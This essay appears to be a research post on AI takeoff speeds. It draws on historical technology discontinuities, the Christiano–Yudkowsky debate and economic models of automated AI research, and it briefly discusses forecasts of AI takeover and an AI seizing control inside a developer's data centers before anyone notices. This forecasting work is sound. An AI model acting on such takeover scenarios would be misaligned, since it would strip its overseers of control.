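By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but warns that the numbers might be a bit off and that someone should check this quick observation before relying on it.

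Discontinuities and sharp changes of pace occurred in the same trends much more often than chance would produce. Twenty of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years. If 14 of those 20 were also among the 15 trends that changed pace sharply, then at most six of the other 23 trends had a discontinuity that large.

Part of the overlap probably comes from the method. When records are several years apart, a sudden acceleration can put the next record ten years ahead of the old trend even if the technology has not jumped. The researchers would then see both a discontinuity and a rate change at the same date. Selection could also contribute, since people asked for examples of abrupt progress may have remembered the dramatic cases where both happened together.

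Grace also counted trends, not individual jumps. The cargo capacity of Royal Navy ships alone had 11 discontinuities, and a trend would belong to the 14 even if only one of its jumps coincided with a rate change, so the count doesn't show that nearly every jump starts a period of faster growth. Most of the trends that changed pace had a jump at the time, but that doesn't show what share of jumps were followed by faster growth.

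### How a fast newcomer can cause both

Grace suggests a mechanism that would make jumps and faster growth arrive together. The best available technology sets the record in a field. A newer technology may be much worse but improving much faster, and its progress doesn't affect the record until it catches up. If nothing prevents it from competing, it will eventually pass the older technology by a small margin, and the record will then climb more steeply without jumping.

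A jump occurs if the newcomer must first meet some other requirement. Suppose it improves k times as fast as the incumbent and draws level with it, but cannot compete until d years later. By then it will be ahead by

(k − 1)d

years of the incumbent's progress. This is the same expression as for the lead that a faster growth rate builds up over d years. If the newcomer improves ten times as fast and has to wait ten years, the record will jump by 90 years on the day it enters. The apparent one-time gain is really a decade of faster growth that the record did not include, and the record will continue to rise at the newcomer's pace for as long as the newcomer keeps improving.

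Transatlantic travel is the best example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. On speed alone, it was at most about six years ahead of ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest practical crossing was about 1,600 miles. AI Impacts counts a vehicle in this trend only if it could very probably have carried a living person across the ocean, so the data leave out the first sixteen years of progress in aviation.

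In 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liners. This was 351 years ahead of the trend, because the record had been rising by only about a fifth of a knot a year. By 1945 an airliner had raised it to 288 knots, an average gain of seven knots a year. At that rate, aircraft gained as much speed as the 1919 jump in a little over 11 years.

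A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so to travel far it has to be moving very fast when its engines stop. By Grace's rough calculation, it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union tested successfully, in 1957, flew at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend in the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean. This would have very much surprised anyone extrapolating from the speed of bombers, but someone who followed rockets could have seen their speed rising faster than that of aircraft and predicted a large jump once they had enough range.

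Superconductors fit the pattern less well. The first ceramic superconductor raised the record temperature to 35 kelvin in 1986, and the large jump, to 93, came a year later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the first discovery. It therefore rose 58 kelvin in the first year and about 37 more over the next six. No separate requirement had kept ceramics from competing for the record. Once physicists knew that ceramics could work, they quickly found better ones.

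The Pyramid of Djoser may also have been the first visible result of faster progress in construction. Over about 7,000 years, the tallest known structures had grown from 5 to 13 meters. Then the Egyptians began building enormous stone monuments. Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 meters tall, about 9,000 years ahead of the trend, and four more record-breaking pyramids raised the height to 146.5 meters within about a century. Grace considers the change in the growth rate more fundamental than the jump, and Djoser's pyramid only the start of that change. But the previous record in the data is more than a thousand years older, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from this pyramid and how much from earlier buildings missing from the list.

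### What to expect after a jump

If this mechanism is common, a jump is a reason to expect faster growth, at least for a while. How long the growth will last is much harder to predict. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The intensity of light, by contrast, was still increasing rapidly 65 years after the argon flash. Progress can also stall between fast periods. AI Impacts found that land speed had plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years.

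The cause of a jump offers some guidance about whether further gains will quickly follow. Brunel's ship used several new techniques, including a double iron hull, but there was never enough demand to fill it, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in 1918, fired projectiles to an altitude of about 42 kilometers, 227 years ahead of the trend. It sacrificed accuracy and explosive power to do so, and its altitude record stood for 24 years until the V-2 rocket. Both projects put unusually large resources into one measure and sacrificed others, and there was little reason to expect more gains soon after. Aircraft and lasers, by contrast, were new technologies with much room for improvement.

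The size of a jump, measured in years of past progress, is a poor guide to the growth that follows. That size depends heavily on how slowly the old technology had been improving, which may have nothing to do with how fast the new one will improve. The 351-year discontinuity in Atlantic crossing speed in 1919 was large partly because ocean liners had been getting faster so slowly. The rate at which airplanes had improved since 1903 would have been more useful for predicting how fast people would cross the Atlantic in 1945.

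Growth can also accelerate without a jump, so the absence of one is not evidence of steady growth. Lasers increased the intensity of light at an extraordinary rate without a ten-year discontinuity, so a forecaster who waited for one would have missed the acceleration.

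## Why believers in smooth progress can expect a fast takeoff

Paul Christiano expects AI to accelerate much as light intensity did, very fast but without a large jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. He called this a slow takeoff, but output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, more than six times as fast as today.

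### Why a slower takeoff brings change earlier

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build it first. He also argued that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still change the world almost as much. He concluded that AI capable of producing, say, 50 percent annual growth will arrive before AI capable of producing 100 percent. He thought the gap would probably be years, not months or decades.

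Investors also have a reason to fund the intermediate systems. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world. The earlier company would have had six months of enormous profits. Christiano therefore expects developers to build the weaker systems as soon as they become worthwhile.

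Suppose extremely powerful AI arrives in 2040. In a fast takeoff, the economy grows by about 3 percent a year until then, and growth then jumps straight to 3,000 percent. In a slow takeoff, growth passes 10 percent and then 30 percent during the 2030s. At every date before 2040, the world with the slow takeoff has changed more. This is what Christiano means when he writes that a slower takeoff gives AI a larger impact sooner.

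The comparison assumes the same arrival date in both cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Christiano's main opponent in this debate, thought this was misleading because people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI to transform the world at a later date. Christiano's claim is about the years just before superintelligence, and it doesn't show that those years are close.

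His definition also allows a more abrupt change than the word "slow" suggests. It rules out a jump from 3 percent annual growth straight to 100 percent, but output could grow by 3 percent a year for three years and then by 83 percent in the fourth, which doubles it over four years. Output could then double again in the fifth year alone, and the takeoff would still count as slow.

### Sixteenfold growth in 15 years without a jump

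Suppose that world output takes eight years to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 years | 8 | 2 times | 9 percent |
| Second | 4 years | 12 | 4 times | 19 percent |
| Third | 2 years | 14 | 8 times | 41 percent |
| Fourth | 1 year | 15 | 16 times | 100 percent |

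Output multiplies by 16 in 15 years. At today's pace of one doubling every 25 years, the same growth would take a century, so the economy ends up 85 years ahead of its old trend. A smooth curve passes through all of these points:

output = 16 / (16 − t)

where t is the number of years since the start and output begins at 1. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / (16 − t), so it rises continuously and never leaps.

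This takeoff meets Christiano's definition, since the four-year doubling ends in year 12 and the one-year doubling begins in year 14. But a government that waited for a complete four-year doubling before acting would have only two years to prepare for an economy that doubled annually.

This is hyperbolic growth, so if the halving continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into the 16th year. The 13th doubling would take about 17 hours and the 25th about 15 seconds, and no real economy could build factories and power stations or ship goods that quickly. But Christiano's forecast requires only the first few doublings.

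Output can also pass from four-year to one-year doublings even if AI output grows at a constant rate. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay about how such a takeoff would feel, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the total first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit to three, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total grew from just over one unit to two in those four years. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes it more than one.

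The result changes if AI output grows much faster, quadrupling every year. The economy then first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing half as much as humans to twice as much. Over the preceding four years, total output has grown by only about 50 percent if human output is constant, or about 70 percent if human output grows by 3 percent a year. Under Christiano's definition, this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can therefore depend entirely on the growth rate, with no jump in either case.

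### Hanson's three growth modes

A doubling time of one year sounds absurd for the world economy, but growth has sped up by larger factors before. Robin Hanson divides human history into three growth modes. By his rough estimates, the economy doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years under industry. (World growth has slowed since the decades after the Second World War, which is why the current doubling time is closer to 25 years.)

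Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry then multiplied it by about 67. A third shift of similar size would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson uses this reasoning to forecast an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

These shifts illustrate how much a growth rate can matter. If foragers had become 32 times as productive overnight and then continued growing at their old pace, they would have gained five doublings, or 1.25 million years of progress at that pace. Farming societies achieved five doublings in about 5,000 years. But there have been only two such shifts, and estimates of prehistoric output are largely guesswork. The shifts show that growth rates can change enormously, but they are little help in predicting when the next change will come.

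It is also unclear how smooth the shifts between growth modes were. Hanson fits a separate exponential to each mode, which makes history look like a few fairly distinct bends. Christiano sees hyperbolic growth, which accelerates continuously. On his view, the next acceleration would extend a very old pattern.

AI Impacts tested Christiano's definition on economic history by looking for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The cases it found happened thousands of years ago, including one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around when farming spread. Output estimates for that era are so far apart in time that a gradual acceleration could easily not show up in them.

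The industrial revolution passes the test, which is some evidence that it was smooth. Suppose instead that a new industrial sector that doubled every 15 years had simply grown up beside a farming economy that doubled every 1,000 years. Total output would then have doubled within 30 years after growing by only about 60 percent over the previous 120, and AI Impacts would have counted an exception. Hanson also found that the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming, because industry complemented farming, whereas farming had largely replaced foraging.

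Even the pace of growth in 1700 is open to dispute. One commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, considered growth of 0.14 percent a year already high for its time. At that rate, output doubles in about 500 years, twice as fast as in Hanson's farming era. Another commenter's figures seemed to contradict this, possibly because one set measured population and the other output.

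### Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds on a Discord server in September 2021. According to *MIRI conversations: technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expected investment and capabilities to increase continuously, so the world would already look pretty crazy by the time AGI arrived. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be a sudden phase change.

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denies that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to, but produced very little power. Christiano himself calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument.

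Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or run an economy, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so he said they will find the useful intermediate versions. Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small change to a brain that had evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals was still enough for building spaceships, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

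I find neither argument decisive about future systems, but the record since 2021 favors Christiano on the intermediate ones.

At the time of the debate, OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and was surprisingly good. Christiano thought it was still close to useless, and predicted that coding assistants would gradually improve until they greatly sped up programming, which they have since done. But Yudkowsky's more confident predictions concern AI well beyond this stage, so useful coding assistants do not contradict them.

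Yudkowsky's other main objection concerns AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that a system mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops have thresholds. If each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 it grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, and the second has grown by about the same factor.

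This is a good argument that a tiny improvement can have huge consequences, but not that there will be a jump. Just above the threshold, the reaction takes 693 generations to double. If a generation of AI took a month, that would be 58 years, and if it took an hour, 29 days. Crossing the threshold changes the growth rate only slightly at first, and the speed of what follows depends on how long a generation takes and how far above the threshold the process goes.

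Christiano's own picture of AI research also ends in explosive growth. AI starts out contributing less than human researchers, but its contribution grows faster and eventually overtakes theirs. He guessed that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the doubling time kept halving, the formula would fit all the remaining doublings within a year.

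He also said he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and later began doing so. All the improvement that had built up in the meantime would then take effect at once. This resembles the case of aircraft, which could not cross the Atlantic until 1919.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer than their labels suggest. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply to the argument from evolution, points out that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts, and concludes that even settling the dispute would probably have few implications for AI safety work. That may go too far, because a few years of visible, growing disruption would give governments a warning that Yudkowsky thinks they will not get.

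### When output is the wrong thing to watch

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to stay near its usual growth rate until AI killed everyone. Then output would never double in four years or in one year, and Christiano's test would have no result. He argued that even very capable AI might raise output slowly because regulation and bureaucracy hold back so much of the economy. Translation software cannot remove legal barriers to trade, and faster vaccine design does not help much if approval takes most of the time.

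Kokotajlo raised a related objection in his essay. He argued that the most important moment is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how AI turns out. It could come well before or well after world output accelerates, and he thinks it will probably come before. A company could use its best AI for research inside its own data centers, and that AI could become powerful enough to take control before many businesses had adopted it. In that case, economic statistics would show nothing unusual until after the point of no return.

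History offers a partial precedent. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay picked 1700 as the time when growth first seemed to be accelerating sharply, and argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. Another gave a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. In that case, an observer would recognize the new growth mode only at the end of the second doubling, 22 years after the acceleration began.

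Forecasts of takeoff speed change with the measure used. In one exchange, Christiano put the chance of a soft takeoff at 70 percent and Kokotajlo put it at 30. Kokotajlo was using an intuitive definition, and when takeoff was defined by how quickly world output doubled, he put the chance of a *fast* takeoff at about 85 percent. He reasoned that a slow takeoff requires AI short of superintelligence to spread through the economy and double it before superintelligence arrives, and he expected superintelligence to arrive too soon.

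Christiano chose output because he considered it a good indicator of other effects, including military power. Governments also already measure it. But output depends on how widely people use AI as well as how capable AI is, so it can lag far behind capabilities when they improve faster than businesses can adopt them.

The name "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that people may also take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. A commenter objected that "smooth" doesn't indicate how long a takeoff lasts either. For example, superintelligence might need only about three times as much computing power as the first AI that transforms the economy. If developers scaled up steadily, the two could arrive a year apart, making the takeoff both smooth and short.

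In the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compared smooth progress to Mount Everest. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was describing Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

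### What Christiano expected in late 2026

World output has not doubled in four years, and AI has had no obvious effect on its growth, so takeoff has not begun by Christiano's original measure. Some people think it has begun in a form the older debate did not foresee, since AI already raises productivity in programming and mathematics but is still worse than people at many other things.

Christiano's forecasts have become much more urgent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them among the prominent reactions to a METR report on the pace of AI research. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems rather than people would be in control, "something like a coin flip" if development continued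 as fast as possible. In an interview for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if developers did not slow down.

In the second lecture, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. He also argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning research. A decade of progress in a month is 120 times the old rate. But one month is too short to tell whether this was a one-time jump or whether mathematics will keep advancing at close to that pace.

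These statements show a change in Christiano's timing, but they do not show that he has abandoned continuity. He said that the danger was once hypothetical, at some point in the future, but was now severe and within the next six to 12 months. He also called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months extremely alarming. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the interview in which he gave his main short-term worry, which is that AI development is increasingly automated, rapidly increasing the quality and quantity of labor that goes into it. That is continuing acceleration, the same mechanism he described in 2021, and it does not depend on a sudden discovery. Mowshowitz thinks that, except for the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016.

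Christiano said there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth" while arguing that people would probably have to slow the process down. So he seems to have been talking about how well society would cope, not whether capabilities would jump.

Christiano's 2018 prediction about output is harder to reconcile with the new dates. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made the economy double every year, there would be little time for a four-year doubling first. The prediction could still hold if factories and infrastructure took years to catch up with software, or if growth accelerated as sharply as in the example with a single year of 83 percent. Otherwise, the takeoff would be fast by his definition even if capabilities improved continuously.

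Other forecasters disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that even a chance of around 20 percent is high enough to require a serious plan.

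## How automated research could keep the growth rate rising

The acceleration that Christiano expects depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the AI research, and that research produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. Most recent analyses focus on software, meaning the algorithms, training data and techniques that let a company get more out of the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this is because a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

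The loop already operates to some extent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. This estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that models produced in one set of tests on research tasks of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

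Expanding research input through automation could cause a one-time jump in level, a one-time rise in the growth rate, or a growth rate that keeps rising. Which of these happens depends on how research input turns into progress.

### Why a bigger research effort brings only a temporary speed-up

The standard model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing, and let L be research input. Then

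growth rate of A = c L^λ A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it improve only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve halves every time A doubles.

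The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. For software to improve at a steady rate, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at a rate n, software efficiency therefore grows at the rate

g = r n

When r is 1, a field whose research input doubles every year has software that also doubles in efficiency every year.

Now suppose that a new tool makes every researcher in this field four times as productive overnight but never gets any better. Let λ and β both be 1. Software at first improves four times as fast as before. After a year it is 2.5 times as efficient as it would have been, but the easiest ideas are gone, and the growth rate has fallen to 1.6 times its old value. After five years, the growth rate is only 2 percent above the old one. Efficiency settles at four times the old trend, a lead of two years of past progress. In general, multiplying L once by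 a factor m eventually raises A by a factor of

m^r

The tool has produced a one-time jump, spread over a few years. To keep software improving four times as fast, research input would have to *grow* four times as fast, doubling every three months instead of every year, and no company can hire people at that rate for long.

### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and substituting L = kA gives

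growth rate of A = c k^λ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1, stay the same length if r is 1, and get longer if r is below 1. The table shows an example of each, with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| Doubling of A | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year |
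| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 16 years |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

When r is 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.5, AI still improves itself indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

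The feedback also changes the effect of a one-time gain. Suppose the company quadruples the number of chips running its AI researchers. If r and λ are both 1, software improves four times as fast from then on, because the growing workforce exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If r is above 1, progress accelerates from a higher starting speed, and if r is below 1, the extra speed fades. When the researchers were human, the same fourfold increase in research input raised the level of software but not its long-run growth rate.

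### A weak loop can still raise the growth rate

AI does not yet do all the research, so research input rises less than in proportion to A. Suppose that each 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises research input by φ percent, on top of growth at a rate n from hiring and new computers. The steady growth rate becomes

g = r n / (1 − rφ)

The product rφ is the strength of the loop. If it is 0.5, software improves twice as fast as it would without the loop. If it is 0.9, software improves ten times as fast. At 1, the formula breaks down because growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still cause a lasting rise in the growth rate, provided that hiring and computer purchases keep growing, so a doubled rate of progress does not prove that an explosion is happening.

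Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI's abilities, by about seven points. They take r to be about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

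Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.6, which would eventually more than double the growth rate but not keep it rising. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

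Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up software progress by only 11 to 25 percent. He argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does best. He also argues that companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain their pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

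Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no signs of acceleration. In November, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This finding is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that weak, but compatible with his main claim that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

### Estimates of the returns to research

r matters most if AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They concluded that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first AI able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months without more chips,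 which they call a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrive at a median r of 1.2. They start from an Epoch estimate that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
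|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 58 percent. The adjustments nearly triple the original estimate and then cut it by 70 percent. Several of them rest on judgment, and a modest change to any of those could move the result across 1.

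Even if r is 1.2, the acceleration could be slow. With Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the one before. At that pace, software would need to improve by 20 orders of magnitude before progress was ten times as fast, but they expect it to reach its limits after 6 to 16. They also assume that r falls as those limits approach.

Most of the speed in their median case comes from the moment of full automation. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor would increase 900-fold, but they estimate that software would improve only about eight times as fast, partly because of limited compute for experiments. With r close to 1, that speed would last for a while, so their median case is closer to a one-time rise in the growth rate than to continuing acceleration.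 They give a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research input and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields. The estimate was highest for language models, the only field whose 90 percent interval, about 1.1 to 3.2, was entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the method misses ideas borrowed from other fields. It also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate.

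Chan and colleagues use the averages from these three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how quickly a fully automated loop would accelerate. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

That λ is hard to believe. It means that doubling the research staff would make software improve 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32.

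### How much faster researchers must be working

The model also works backward, from a measured speed-up to the labor needed to produce it. Ajeya Cotra of METR does this for the doubled progress at Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She estimates labor uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it.

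Overall progress here means the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, algorithms must then supply 1.5 times the old total instead of half of it, so they must improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be somewhat smaller than a doubling and AI may not account for all of it.

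Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. This figure is sensitive to the assumed exponent. If labor's exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed of algorithmic research would take about 16 times as much labor rather than 9.

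An uplift of 4 to 9 would have been enough when the speed-up began. Since then, researchers have used up easy ideas faster than usual, so Cotra guesses that they now need an uplift of about 10. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

In the standard model, this requirement can grow quickly. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 for labor and compute combined, and that software efficiency used to triple every year but now improves twice as fast. To sustain the doubled pace, labor uplift has to be 4 at the start, about 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. An uplift that stopped at 10 would sustain it for less than half a year.

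Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, reached a lower figure in July 2026 by starting from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging, which was eight times as much per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. If coding and other work combine the way labor and compute do in Cotra's calculation, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

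This result hardly depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. For example, if other work is a serious bottleneck, AI must have sped up coding enormously to raise output eightfold, which frees a lot of time for the other work. The range falls to about 2.3 to 2.7 after accounting for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and Kwa settles on 2.5. If AI also writes longer code for the same purpose, the uplift could be about 2.

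Kwa uses an exponent of 0.55 for labor and estimates that doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. With that exponent, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4, so the two formulas nearly agree, and the difference comes from the evidence. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and speed up overall progress by less than a third.

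Both estimates could be right if uplift rose steeply between the spring and October, or if AI helps a lot with work other than coding. Cotra's figure depends on how much of the measured doubling AI caused, and Kwa's depends on whether eight times as much code is nearly eight times as valuable.

### Scarce compute for experiments

Researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher would have far less compute.

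Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labor for one third. If only labor grows, the relevant r is therefore a third of the usual one. Even their estimate for language models then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. If labor cannot replace experiments at all, an explosion is impossible on a fixed stock of chips, however high r is.

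Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. Chan and colleagues point out that this may not help. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs, more efficient algorithms increase the size of both, so researchers can run no more experiments than before.

Davidson and Houlden's stronger reply is that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies can't run many more of these than they used to, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. They conclude that past software progress can't have depended on a growing number of such experiments, and therefore lower r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, whereas Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. The choice between these adjustments can by itself determine whether the estimate of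 r is above or below 1, and historical data can't settle which is right. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only when a company trains with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one example, and its gains are relatively small when compute is low. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available training compute limits the gains from better algorithms. Automated research would then quickly reach that limit and produce a one-time jump.

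In practice the stock of chips is growing. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, and that growth would continue to raise research input even if the loop could not sustain itself.

### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Toby Ord examines the effect of such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If each round of AI improving AI takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can fit into a year, so the growth curve can never become vertical.

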